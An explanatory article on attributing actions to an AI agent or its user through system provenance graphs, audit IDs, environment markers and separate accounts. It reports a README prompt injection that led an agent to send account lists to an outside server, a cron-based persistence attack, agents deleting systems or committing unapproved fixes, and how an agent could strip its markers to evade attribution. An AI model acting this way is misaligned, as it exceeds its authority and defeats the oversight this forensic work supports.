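# Telling an AI agent's actions from its user's through system provenance

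## The problem: an agent acts under its user's account

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a web browser. Many agents run on a person's computer under that person's account, with access to any files, passwords and signed-in websites the account can reach. Operating systems separate accounts well, and their logs record which account took each action, but they do much less to separate two parties who share an account. If a file is deleted, the log entry lists the person's account whether the person typed the delete command or the model chose it.

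Research on intrusion detection suggests a better way. For about two decades, researchers have used provenance graphs to record how processes, files and network connections affect one another, and to trace attacks back to their causes. Several groups have recently adapted the method to agents. How well it can separate an agent's actions from a person's depends on what happens inside the machine between a request and its effects, and on what someone means by asking who did it.

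### From a request to system calls

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual agent into three parts: a language model that does the reasoning, a framework that runs the tools, and a control loop that passes prompts and results between them. The model often runs on a company's servers and returns only text. Some of that text is a tool call, a request for the agent program to carry out one action, such as running a command. The program on the laptop carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model picks the next step. Anthropic calls this program the harness to distinguish it from the model.

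Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, uses the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. The model might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, without the user choosing any of these steps.

Every step goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls how programs reach files, the network and each other. To open or delete a file, a program makes a system call, a request to the kernel, which checks whether the account has the right to do that. A process is a running program. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, each process has a number, and the kernel also keeps the number of its parent, the process that created it. Starting a program on Linux usually takes two system calls. A process calls fork to create a copy of itself, the child,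 which then calls execve to replace its own program with another. When someone types a delete command into a shell, the shell forks, the child uses execve to run the program rm, and rm makes a system call to remove the file.

An agent's shell tool works in the same way. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a request to find and fix a bug in a login module turns into system calls that open source files, start the compiler gcc and start Python to run tests. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduces any program's interactions with the kernel to six operations: fork, exec, exit, read, write and rename. Deletion, which appears in the examples below, is not listed separately. At this level, a person's work and an agent's work consist of the same kinds of operations.

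Each process also has a user ID, the number of an account. A child process inherits copies of its parent's IDs, and its real user ID, which determines who owns the process, stays the same when it starts another program. So if a developer logs in as user 1000 and starts an agent, the agent runs as user 1000, as do the shell it opens and, normally, every command in that shell. This requires no stolen or forged credentials, and Anthropic presents it as a feature: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

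### What the logs record

Linux's audit system can write a log entry each time a program makes a chosen system call. Red Hat's *Auditing the system* lists "recording commands run by a user" as one use of the system, a description based on the assumption that a user runs the commands.

Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* shows a sample entry for a failed attempt to read a server's configuration file with the program cat. The user ID and the login user ID are both 1000. Linux sets the login user ID at login and keeps it even if the person later switches accounts. The entry also contains the process number (3538), the parent process's number (2686), the terminal, and the program's name and location. If the user's agent had run cat instead, both user IDs would still be 1000. The process numbers would differ, but they differ between any two runs, and the parent's number helps an investigator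 only if another record shows which program process 2686 was.

Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat at the RSA security conference in March 2026 that an agent running someone's browser "looks indistinguishable" from that person running it. VentureBeat limits the claim to most default logging configurations, and Zaitsev said that walking up the process tree, from a process to whatever started it, separates the two. CrowdStrike sells software that does this, so his is a vendor's view, but the claim that the two look the same follows from the way processes inherit user IDs.

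*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a specification by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for passing access rights between online services, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If A impersonates B, then A holds B's rights and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity, and everyone understands that A is acting for B. An agent on a laptop normally impersonates its user in effect, even if nobody decided that it should. *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises against this because reusing a person's credentials makes it impossible to tell agent from human in audit logs. It also warns against putting several agents on one shared account, which makes it harder to tell which of them acted. The advice suits cloud services, where an administrator assigns identities anyway, but it fits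 less well with a coding agent whose appeal is that it works with the developer's own files, tools and logins.

An agent's own log helps a lot in simple cases, but it records only what the agent program reported. Claude Code, for instance, writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file in the user's home directory. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, point out that a declared shell command does not prove that the corresponding process ran. Cui and colleagues note that scripts and child processes can also act on the system without any entry in the agent's trace. One tool call that runs a test script may rewrite a dozen files, and the agent's log might show only the name of the script. So the absence of a delete command from the log doesn't prove that the developer typed one.

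### Four events on one laptop

A developer might have a coding agent open in one terminal window and an ordinary shell in another, on the same laptop and under the same account.

- **Event A.** The developer types a delete command.
- **Event B.** The agent runs the same command.
- **Event C.** A scheduled job runs, an hour later, a script that the agent wrote and the developer edited.
- **Event D.** The agent clicks a button in the developer's signed-in browser.

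Events A and B leave nearly the same audit entry, but the rm process descends from the developer's shell in one case and from the agent program in the other.

Event C removes that difference because the scheduler (usually a system service called cron) starts the script, and by then the agent may have exited. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind in *AgentLoupe*. An agent writes a script and a schedule entry for it, and an hour later cron launches a shell that runs the script and connects to the attacker's address. The agent is not among that shell's ancestors, and only the files it wrote connect the shell to it. Event C is harder still because the developer also edited the script, so even a complete history of the script includes two authors.

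Event D may involve no new process. The developer opened the browser, and the browser sends the website a request with the developer's login attached. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) observes more generally that an affected service has the accounts and the traffic, which identify neither the model vendor nor the session behind the agent. A website may still be able to tell that some agent is at work. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports an instrumented test site that used request timing, encryption fingerprints, page-request headers and browser behaviour to identify six web agents, human visitors and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy in its experimental setup. It's unclear how much of that would carry over to event D, because the headers and encryption fingerprint could be those of the developer's usual browser. In that case, the site would have to rely on timing and behaviour.

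### Three questions inside "who did it?"

The question "who did it?" can refer to the executor, the process that performed the action; the initiator, the person or model that chose it; or the authority, the person whose instruction or permission covered it.

| Event | Executor | Initiator | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | rm, started from the developer's shell | The developer | The developer |
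| B | rm, started from the agent program | The model | The developer, if the request or a permission covered the deletion |
| C | A shell, started by the scheduler | Depends on who wrote the lines that mattered and who set the schedule | Depends on what the developer accepted when editing |
| D | The browser, started by the developer | The model | The developer, if the request covered the click |

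All three answers point directly to the same person only in event A. In event C, an investigator can be certain about the executor and still know almost nothing about the other two.

Knowing that the agent program executed a command doesn't show who initiated it either. If the developer had told the agent, word for word, to run that delete command, the processes could be identical to those in event B, but the developer would have made the choice. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), which studies the traces left by the personal assistant OpenClaw, therefore uses a scale that runs from directly instructed to indeterminate.

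*Behind the Prompt* (2026) makes a stronger argument about posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Any post that an agent seems to have written on its own could also have come from a private instruction that outside readers can't see. The paper makes an exception for replies that arrive faster than a person could have written and sent an instruction. An agent's actions are easier to distinguish on a laptop, because the developer's prompts are often saved on the disk, but the argument still applies wherever those prompts are missing.

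Authority is harder to determine from system records, since it depends on what a person agreed to. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands, so a developer who approves a deletion has authorised it. In auto mode, the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the developer. The authority for event B then comes from the developer's original request and standing choice of mode. Whether "clean up the project" covered this particular file depends on what the developer meant, which system calls don't record.

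Prompt injection further separates the questions of what executed an action, what chose it and whether the user authorised it. In prompt injection, text that an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Zheng and colleagues tested a case in which a user told an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the system's list of accounts to an outside server. The agent's processes executed the transfer, and the model chose it under a stranger's influence, but the user had authorised only the build.

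A dispute at Amazon shows the same confusion outside the laboratory. According to the Financial Times, as reported in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes in December 2025, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. A 13-hour interruption followed. The newspaper also reported that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that nobody else had to approve the changes. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", namely misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides were addressing different questions. The newspaper's sources were identifying what initiated the deletion, while Amazon was talking about permissions, and told the newspaper that the engineer's were broader than expected. Both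 accounts can be true, though "not AI" would be a poor answer if the question is what chose the deletion.

Standards bodies have not settled how to record the authority an agent acts under. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how to bind agent actions "back to human authorization" in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST.

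### Wrong answers and "unknown"

An investigator who mistakes an agent's action for its user's will blame the user for something the agent did. Default logs make this mistake easy because they record only the user's account name, and an employee may lose their job as a result.

Mistaking a user's action for the agent's blames the agent for something the person did. A monitoring tool could make this mistake by attributing to the agent everything that happens shortly after the model replies, even if the developer was typing in another window at the time. The mistake would also help a user who wants to hide what they did.

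When two agents share an account, or an agent starts sub-agents, an investigator can also blame one agent for another's actions. Someone then reconfigures the wrong agent while the faulty one keeps running, though no person is unfairly accused.

Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit unknown. They treat abstention, or recording "unknown" when the evidence does not identify a single cause, as a valid result. An optional component of their system links an agent's command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. If two fit, it makes no link rather than choosing the one closer in time to the command.

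Suppose the best candidate is correct with probability *p*, a wrong name does harm *W*, and an answer of "unknown" does harm *U*. Naming the candidate does (1 − *p*)*W* harm on average, so it is better than answering "unknown" only when *p* is greater than 1 − *U*/*W*. If a false accusation is twenty times as bad as an unresolved case, the candidate should be named only if they are more than 95% likely to be the culprit. The threshold can depend on who is accused, so a company might reasonably suspend an agent on evidence far too weak to justify disciplining a person.

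A system that always answers "unknown" never accuses anyone falsely, but it is useless. Abstaining only when the evidence is ambiguous does not protect against missing evidence. In Wong and Chen's tests, the component abstained when it had observed several candidates, but when the evidence was incomplete it could find a single match that was false. If the monitor misses the right process, a wrong one may be the only candidate left, so the case looks unambiguous.

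The answer to one of the three questions can also be "unknown" while the others are known. For event C, a careful record could show that the scheduler started the shell, the agent wrote the script, and someone later changed it in the developer's editor, while leaving the initiator unknown. This would help an investigator more than the account name, which is the developer's for all four events.

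## How a provenance graph is recorded and traced back to a cause

A provenance graph joins the separate records that an investigator would otherwise have to match by process number. It also includes links that don't run from parent to child, such as the one between the agent and event C through the script.

### Nodes, edges and the direction of influence

In *PIDSMAKER*, Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) define a provenance graph as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*). The nodes in *V* are processes, files and network sockets (a socket is a program's end of a network connection). Each has a type and attributes, such as a file's path or a process's command line. The edges in *E* are interactions. An edge (*u*, *v*, *t*, *o*) means that *u* affected *v* at time *t* through operation *o*. Two edges form a chain if the second starts at the node where the first ends and happens later.

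Each arrow in the graph points in the direction of influence, which may be opposite to the direction of the action. When a process reads a file, the process acts on the file, but information moves from the file to the process. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes each event by the thing that acts and the thing it acts on, so anyone tracing influence through such a list must first reverse the direction of the reads. The table below gives the main cases, following *Analyzing Intrusions Using Operating System Level Information Flow* (King, 2006) and *SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2018).

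| What happens | Typical system calls | Direction of influence |
|---|---|---|
| A process creates another | fork, clone | Parent → child |
| A process starts running a program file | execve | File → process |
| A process reads a file or receives data | read, recvmsg | File or socket → process |
| A process writes a file or sends data | write, sendmsg | Process → file or socket |
| A process deletes or renames a file | unlink, rename | Process → file name |
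| A process maps a file into its memory | mmap | Either way or both, depending on permissions |

King's scheme treats a file and its name as separate objects. It identifies the file by the file system's internal number, so renaming the file doesn't break the trail, and a deletion acts on the name. King's main measurements left out the creation, deletion and renaming of names. A recorder with the same gap would show the rm processes in events A and B but not the deletions.

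*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) presents CamFlow, a recorder for Linux that creates a new node whenever information flows into an object. Otherwise, a process that reads a file and then changes it would form a loop with that file. Separate nodes for the old and new versions keep the graph free of loops, and every path follows the order of events.

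CamFlow follows W3C PROV, a web standard in which "agent" instead means the person or organisation on whose behalf a process runs. On a computer, this is usually a user account. The standard therefore provides a way to record responsibility, but events A and B would be recorded under the same account.

### Tracing an event backward

Samuel King and Peter Chen introduced BackTracker in 2003 to find out how intruders had broken into a computer. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Inam, Chen and colleagues, calls it the first use of provenance to investigate intrusions. The investigator picks a starting object, such as a missing file, and a time by which something was known to be wrong. BackTracker gives each object that enters the graph a time limit *L* and considers only events before that limit.

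1. Put the starting object *X* in the graph and set *L*(*X*) to the chosen time.
2. Read the log from the newest event to the oldest.
3. Keep an event in which *u* affected *v* at time *t* only if *v* is already in the graph and *t* < *L*(*v*).
4. For each event kept, add the edge. If *u* is new, add it too and set *L*(*u*) = *t*.

Step 4 sets a limit because anything that happened to *u* after time *t* came too late to affect *v* through that event. Each object's limit needs to be set only once. The log is read backward, so the first event to bring *u* into the graph is also the latest relevant one and gives the loosest limit.

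Some interactions, such as two processes sharing memory, last for a while. If *u* could affect *v* from time *x* to time *y*, the algorithm keeps the interaction when *x* < *L*(*v*) and sets *u*'s limit to the earlier of *L*(*v*) and *y*.

Suppose the developer's laptop produced the following log, in which the developer and the agent each run "rm draft.txt" in different folders. The log leaves out the shell through which an agent program usually runs its command.

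| Time | Event | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shell 1 starts the agent program | shell 1 → agent program |
| 2 | The agent program reads README.md | README.md → agent program |
| 3 | Shell 2 starts rm as process 301 | shell 2 → rm 301 |
| 4 | rm 301 deletes docs/draft.txt (event A) | rm 301 → docs/draft.txt |
| 5 | The agent program receives a reply from the model | model connection → agent program |
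| 6 | The agent program starts rm as process 302 | agent program → rm 302 |
| 7 | The agent program reads TODO.md | TODO.md → agent program |
| 8 | rm 302 deletes src/draft.txt (event B) | rm 302 → src/draft.txt |

At time 9, the developer notices that src/draft.txt is missing. The trace starts from that name, with a time limit of 9, and works upward through the table.

- **Time 8:** rm 302 affected src/draft.txt before time 9, so it joins the graph with a limit of 8.
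- **Time 7:** TODO.md affected the agent program, which isn't in the graph yet, so the algorithm skips the event.
- **Time 6:** The agent program started rm 302 before time 8, so it joins with a limit of 6.
- **Time 5:** The model's reply reached the agent program before time 6, so the connection joins with a limit of 5.
- **Times 4 and 3:** Neither docs/draft.txt nor rm 301 is in the graph, so the algorithm skips both events.
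- **Times 2 and 1:** README.md and shell 1 both affected the agent program before time 6, so both join.

The result has six objects and five edges. TODO.md is missing because the agent program read it after starting rm 302. A trace from docs/draft.txt keeps only the events at times 4 and 3, and ends at shell 2.

With a longer log, an investigator could trace both shells back to the same login session, since the developer opened both. Only one of the two deletions has the agent program on its path, but this helps the investigator tell them apart only if they can recognise that process as an agent.

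Determining whether TODO.md led to the deletion also depends on a complete log. An agent program could keep one shell open and send it commands through a pipe, a channel between two processes. If the program had read TODO.md and then sent the delete command that way, the path from TODO.md to the deletion would run through the pipe. A recorder that ignored pipes would miss this path, and TODO.md would be wrongly ruled out as a cause.

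Real logs are much larger. On 12 March 2003, intruders attacked a honeypot, a machine the BackTracker researchers had set up to be attacked. They noticed that someone had altered its login program. The log for 24 hours held 155,344 objects and 1,204,166 events. Backward tracing cut these to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, and filtering reduced the graph to 24 objects and 28 events.

Some of the clutter came from one of the researchers, who had logged in several times that day to look for intruders. The researcher's sessions were linked to the intruder's through files that login sessions routinely read and write, such as the shell's command history. BackTracker's filters ignored these files, though King accepts that this can remove a real link. A person and an agent working in the same project folder share many more files than these sessions did.

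Another filter hides any file that programs read but nobody changed during the period under study. King considers this safe because the attacker can't have altered such a file in that time. It is less safe with an agent, because a README with a hidden instruction may have been on the disk for weeks, and the filter would hide it even though its text was the attack.

### Tracing an event forward

Forward tracing starts from a suspected cause and looks for everything it could have affected. The program reads the log from oldest to newest and keeps an event if its source is already in the graph and the event came after the source was affected. It then adds the object at the other end of the event to the graph and treats it as affected from the time of that event.

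In the example, the trace from README.md reaches the agent program at time 2, rm 302 at time 6 and src/draft.txt at time 8. It never reaches docs/draft.txt. The trace from TODO.md reaches the agent program at time 7 and stops there, because the log records no later action by the agent program.

King argues that forward tracing is fundamentally harder than backward tracing. A process has one parent but can have any number of children, so the graph grows faster in the forward direction. Filtering also loses more information, because every relevant event removed is part of what the intruder did, whereas a search for the entry point can discard many events as long as it keeps the entry point itself.

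In an April 2005 attack on a Windows XP honeypot, tracing backward from a known worm, mslaugh.exe, led to svchost.exe, a Windows process that hosts system services. Tracing forward from there revealed a second copy of the worm and the settings that would restart it after a reboot. The forward trace also included a legitimate Windows service and a program that a different attacker had installed, because both had come from the same svchost.exe process. Tracing through an agent program that serves several requests in one session could mix up their effects in the same way.

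### Where the events come from

BackTracker could run the whole operating system in a virtual machine and record events from outside the virtual machine. Most later recorders work in or close to the kernel, and where they run affects which events they capture.

The Linux audit system records system calls that match an administrator's rules. It can include failed attempts, which may help show that an agent tried to delete something it had no right to. But it starts too late in the boot process to trace every program back to the first one. It also produces a flat list, so other software has to build the graph. Han, Pasquier and Seltzer (2018) warn in *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* that it is harder to ensure a graph built this way is complete or correct.

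One reason is that the recorder must log many kinds of system calls. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich) logs 80 of them to build even a coarse graph. A read call, for example, identifies its file only by a temporary number, so the recorder must also follow every call that assigns, copies or closes such numbers. If it misses one, it may attach a later read to the wrong file or to none.

Event Tracing for Windows is the equivalent built into Windows. A Windows graph also needs nodes for the registry, the database where Windows and its programs keep their settings. A program can write a registry entry that makes Windows start another program later, much as the schedule does in event C. Hossain and colleagues received Windows data that was about as detailed as Windows event logs. It included network connections but not the individual reads and writes on them. In the example, such data would record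 the agent program's connection to the model's server, but not the reply at time 5.

Three research systems, Hi-Fi, Linux Provenance Modules and CamFlow, record activity at kernel security hooks, the points where Linux calls a security module to decide whether to allow an access. Inam and colleagues favour recording there because researchers have checked at length that the hooks cover all security-sensitive operations, and because recording can begin early enough to trace every process back to the first. But Linux applies its ordinary permission checks before it reaches the hooks, so these systems can't reliably record refused attempts. CamFlow also needs a separate networking facility to record outgoing packets, which have no suitable hook.

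eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into a running Linux kernel, which first checks that they will finish and won't misuse memory. It is a way to install a recorder, so what it sees depends on where the administrator attaches it. An eBPF program at the system-call interface sees much what the audit system sees, and one at a security hook sees what CamFlow sees there. The great advantage is practical. Sekar and colleagues needed no changes to the kernel, which operators of working systems are reluctant to make. All these recorders can slow a computer down, and some lose events when it is busy, so a gap in a trace may be a lost record.

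Periodic sampling, in which a monitor lists the running processes at fixed intervals, uses less computing power but misses much more. It can catch a process that keeps running, and the BackTracker researchers found one intrusion by spotting an unfamiliar process in such a list. But a delete command will probably finish between samples. If rm runs for 5 milliseconds and the monitor samples once a second, the chance of catching it is about 0.5%. Even a sample that caught it would show only the process and its parent, not the files it read or changed.

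### From forensics to real-time reconstruction

BackTracker could start only after somebody had noticed a problem. In 2015 the US defence research agency DARPA launched Transparent Computing, a four-year programme to make the inner workings of computers visible enough to catch long, stealthy attacks. Some teams built recorders for Windows, Linux and FreeBSD, and a red team playing the attacker broke into the machines. SLEUTH tried to find and reconstruct the attacks from the recorded events as they arrived, without anyone specifying what to look for.

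SLEUTH tags each file, connection and process with a trust level. Data from an outside network address starts as "unknown", and by default an output gets the lowest trust level of any of its inputs. A process has separate tags for its code and data, which greatly reduces false alarms. SLEUTH raises an alarm when, for instance, a trusted process runs an untrusted file, or a process running untrusted code sends sensitive data over the network.

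SLEUTH searches backward from the alarm for the path with the lowest total weight to an untrusted entry point. A step from a trusted node to an untrusted source has a weight of 0, a step between untrusted nodes has a weight of 1, and a step between trusted nodes has a high weight. BackTracker keeps everything that could have contributed to the alarm, while SLEUTH selects the most suspicious explanation. SLEUTH's result is much easier to read, but it depends on a judgement built into the weights. Before accusing somebody, an investigator should know that other paths may exist.

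The test covered eight attack campaigns, 358 hours and about 73 million events, of which more than 99.9% on average were harmless. By Hossain and colleagues' count, SLEUTH correctly identified 174 of the programs, files and connections involved in the attacks, missed two and wrongly included none. The count covers only what the recorders captured. They lost some of the attacker's activity in one of the eight campaigns and failed to record the attack in a ninth, which was left out of the results.

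The red team also listed 21 items that SLEUTH had wrongly attributed to one attack. Hossain and colleagues traced these to testing and administration after the exercise, when the recorder should have been off, and did not count them as errors. That is reasonable for a test of attack detection, but it is worrying for working out who did what on a shared machine, because SLEUTH had attributed the administrators' work to the attacker.

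SLEUTH processed the logs in a few minutes. Hossain and colleagues report just under three, though the run times they list add up to nearly four. They contrast this with BackTracker's three hours for a 24-hour log, which is somewhat unfair because King's dissertation gives about 26 seconds for BackTracker's largest log after a move to a database. SLEUTH's bigger advance was finding its own starting points while the events were still coming in.

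Its rules would need to change for a laptop that runs an agent. A model's replies usually come from an outside address, so by default they would count as unknown, and so would any script the agent wrote after reading them. Running that script would probably set off an alarm even if the developer had asked for it.

Researchers still rely on the programme's recordings. Bilot and colleagues' 2026 toolkit for comparing detectors uses 13 datasets from Transparent Computing and a related DARPA collection, all made before today's coding agents existed. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) lists provenance forensics among the security techniques still limited by human effort and complexity.

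### What "causal" means here

Papers on provenance often call these graphs causal, but a path in one shows only that influence was possible. King explicitly assumes that everything that has flowed into an object is a cause of everything the object does afterwards, even if it no longer uses that information. Li and colleagues note that two events can be linked in the graph without any data or control having passed between them.

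In the example, README.md, the model's reply and shell 1 all appear as possible causes of event B, and the graph doesn't show which is more likely. The README might contain a hidden order to delete the file, or only installation instructions. The longer an agent program runs, the more such inputs it collects. This problem is known as dependency explosion.

To show that the README made a difference, an investigator would have to find out what would have happened without it. The investigator could restore the laptop to its earlier state and run the agent several times with the README and several times without it, since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the agent deleted the file in nine runs out of ten with the README and in none without it, the README would be a likely cause. If it deleted the file in nine runs out of ten either way, the README probably had little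 effect. The provenance graph of the original incident would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart.

The absence of a path is stronger evidence, provided that the record is complete. No path leads from the agent program to docs/draft.txt, so nothing the agent did inside the computer caused event A. But the agent might still have printed a message recommending the deletion, and the developer might have read it and typed the command in the other window. The agent would then have influenced the deletion through the developer, which the kernel can't record.

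The graph reveals even less about who chose an action. For example, Sekar and colleagues' recorder logs the details of each read and write but not the data. It would show that a reply arrived at time 5, but not the content of the reply or of the developer's request.

Investigators of ordinary intrusions face this problem too. In one of the DARPA campaigns, the attacker logged in with stolen credentials, and the audit data contained no direct evidence of the theft. Hossain and colleagues inferred it from the session's later activity.

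The altered login program of March 2003 is an even closer parallel to a machine shared by a person and an agent. The intruder downloaded a malicious program but did not run it. One of the researchers later logged in, noticed the strange file and ran it, and it replaced the login program. BackTracker's graph correctly connected the damage to both the intruder's download and the researcher's login session, but it could not show that the researcher had run the file out of curiosity.

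## Identifying the agent's processes by ancestry, markers and separate accounts

Tracing src/draft.txt backward led to the agent program, but the graph recorded that program like any other process. Telling event B from event A requires knowing which processes belong to the agent. Monitoring software can often work this out from process records it already keeps. Doing this better requires help from the agent program or a change in how the computer runs it.

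### Walking up the process tree

Zaitsev of CrowdStrike gave VentureBeat the example of Chrome running on a user's computer. If the user opens Chrome from the desktop, the Chrome process descends from the desktop. If the user's Claude Cowork or ChatGPT application launches Chrome, the process descends from that application, and Zaitsev concludes that an agent controls the browser.

The same method works for the two delete commands:

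1. Start with the process that performed the action.
2. Check whether it is a known agent program or part of the user's desktop.
3. If it is neither, move to its parent and check again.
4. Stop at the first match. If the walk reaches a system service or a gap in the records, answer "unknown".

For event B, the walk goes from rm 302 to the agent program and stops. For event A, it goes from rm 301 to shell 2, then to the terminal window and the desktop. A shell isn't evidence of a person, because agents open shells too. The walk must stop at the first match because the developer started the agent from shell 1. If it continued past the agent program, it would reach the desktop and wrongly attribute event B to the developer.

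Step 2 depends on a long list of agent programs. VentureBeat reports that CrowdStrike's software detects more than 1,800 AI applications on its customers' computers. Program names alone can't identify every agent, because an agent written in Python runs as the program python, like any other Python script. If an agent is missing from the list, the walk continues past it to the desktop and wrongly attributes the action to the developer. This is worse than a result of "unknown", because the investigator can't tell from the result that an agent was missed.

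The walk also needs a record of each process's original parent. When a parent exits before its child, Linux gives the child a new parent, often process 1, the first process on the system. An investigator who looks only at the running processes may then find no trace of the agent among the child's ancestors. A provenance graph that recorded the fork when it happened avoids this problem.

Process ancestry doesn't record work that agents pass to each other in messages. In another article from the same conference, VentureBeat (2026) describes an incident at a Fortune 50 company where 100 agents worked together through Slack. One agent found a defect and posted it, and "Agent 12" committed a fix that no human had approved. A process tree could show that Agent 12 made the change, but not which agent reported the defect, because a Slack message doesn't create a parent-child link between processes.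 VentureBeat reports that none of the products it compared tracks such hand-offs.

The article adds that CrowdStrike merges an agent's identity with that of its human operator because, according to Zaitsev, an agent should never have more privileges than the person it works for. This makes sense for permissions but would be a mistake for logs, because a log that kept only the human's name would lose the process tree's evidence of which actions were the agent's.

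### Why the login user ID doesn't help

Several administrators may share root, the Linux account with full control of a machine, so the account name doesn't show who started a process. They usually reach root through sudo, a command that runs a program as another user. The login user ID, which the audit system abbreviates to auid, still identifies the person after this switch.

*Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation* (2016) demonstrates this in a terminal. When user 1000 opens a root shell with sudo, the ordinary ID changes to 0, root's ID, but the login ID stays 1000. Another shell opened from that one also has login ID 1000.

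Debian's *pam_loginuid* manual page describes a module that sets the login ID when someone logs in, for example at the login screen or through the remote-login service sshd. Every child process inherits this ID. The manual page warns administrators not to use the module with sudo or su, which switch accounts, because it would overwrite the login ID with the new account's number.

One change to the Linux kernel's *audit* code went further and allowed a process to set its login ID only if it had none yet. Before that, a process with a special privilege could change its login ID after it was set. Linux had allowed this because an administrator might restart sshd by hand. The restarted service would inherit the administrator's login ID, and without the exception, the next person to log in through it couldn't get their own. On newer systems, the service manager systemd restarts sshd, so sshd starts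 with no login ID and the exception is unnecessary.

The persistent login ID prevents people from concealing their identity by switching to root, but it also makes an agent's actions harder to tell from its user's. Events A and B both carry the developer's login ID, and event B would still carry it if the agent had used sudo.

Linux also numbers each login session. Steve Grubb, who maintains Linux's audit software, explained on its mailing list that all processes in a session inherit this number so that the audit system can distinguish two simultaneous logins to the same account. Two terminal windows on one desktop normally belong to the same login, so the number wouldn't separate A from B. But a developer could give the agent its own login, for instance by connecting to the laptop through the laptop's own remote-login service and starting the agent there. The agent's processes would then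 have a different session number under the same account. This takes almost no effort, though someone has to note which session was the agent's.

### Markers that agents leave in the environment

Every process has environment variables, named pieces of text that hold settings such as the user's language, and normally passes a copy of them to each child process. Aidan Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, points out that coding agents use these variables to identify themselves. Claude Code sets CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID for the tools it starts, Codex sets CODEX_THREAD_ID, and Amp sets AMP_THREAD_ID.

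If the agent in event B is Claude Code, rm 302 inherits a session number and rm 301 has none. The number is more informative than ancestry because it distinguishes two sessions of the same agent, and an investigator can use it to find the right conversation in the agent's log. A process also keeps its copy of the number after its parent exits.

The marker is ordinary text, though, and any program can start a child process without it. Sudo routinely does this because it clears most environment variables by default. If the agent runs a delete command through sudo, the resulting process loses the marker but keeps the login ID and ancestry.

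Something also has to record the marker. The sample audit entry from Red Hat described earlier contains no environment variables, and a command like rm finishes too quickly for anyone to inspect it by hand. A program passes the environment to the kernel when it calls execve, so a recorder could copy the marker then. In Steele's design, a program on the laptop instead reads the marker and reports it to a remote service.

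### Carrying the marker into a cloud log

Steele, who blogs about Amazon's cloud service AWS, wanted to know whether an engineer or an agent on the engineer's laptop had caused a given change in a company's cloud account. Both use the engineer's access. Steele's demonstration from December 2026 works as follows:

1. The agent runs an AWS command-line tool. The tool needs temporary credentials, so it starts a helper program that Steele supplies.
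2. The helper inherits the agent's environment variables and looks for known markers among them.
3. The helper sends what it found to an identity provider, a server that vouches for who is making a request.
4. The identity provider issues a signed token that contains the person's name and, if there is one, the agent and its session.
5. AWS accepts the token in exchange for credentials and copies the details into CloudTrail, its log of activity in the account.

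Step 3 used to be the weak point, because an agent could alter the helper or imitate it to send a false answer. Apple's App Attest, which became available on Macs with macOS 27 in 2026, lets the identity provider check cryptographically that a message came from an unmodified copy of the helper. The helper also identifies itself with a private key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware, and no other application can use that key.

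The agent could also have got around the check by using credentials left on the disk after the developer used the tool. The helper therefore encrypts saved credentials with a second key from the Secure Enclave and ties the encryption to the result of the agent check. Credentials saved for a human request shouldn't decrypt for a request that carries an agent's marker.

Steele published one resulting log entry, for a harmless request that asks AWS which identity the caller is using. These are the fields that bear on attribution:

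| Field | Value | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| subject (under onBehalfOf) | aidan | The person |
| agent | amp | The agent program |
| agent_session | A thread identifier beginning with "T-" | The agent's conversation |
| device_serial | The laptop's serial number | The computer |
| agent_evidence | env | How the helper detected the agent |

The last field would be worth adding to other logs. An investigator can see from it that the entry rests on an environment variable, which is weaker evidence than, say, a separate account.

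Steele calls the detection "best-effort". A malicious agent could start the tool with a clean environment and detach it from its parent process, and the design doesn't try to prevent this. Steele intends the detection for improving operations "rather than locking things down". An AI wrote the code as a demonstration, and Steele hasn't reviewed it closely.

App Attest proves that the genuine helper sent the message, but not that the helper had the right information, because whatever started the helper also chose its environment. A marker in the log is therefore fairly good evidence of an agent, at least when nobody is trying to frame one. A missing marker is much weaker evidence of a person, because an agent may not set a marker, or the marker may have been lost along the way.

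This matters for one use Steele suggests, a rule that gives a person access to certain stored files but refuses the same request from that person's agent. Such a rule grants access when the marker is missing, so it relies on the weaker kind of evidence. It would stop a well-behaved agent from making a mistake, but it wouldn't stop an agent determined to get around it. Requests made with other credentials still appear in CloudTrail, but without the helper's details about the agent. CloudTrail covers only activity in the AWS account, so neither deletion on the laptop would appear in it.

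### Giving the agent its own account

If the developer is user 1000 and the agent runs as user 1001, the ordinary audit entries for events A and B contain different user IDs. This works without a list of agent programs or a marker, and the agent can't remove the user ID as easily as it can clear a variable.

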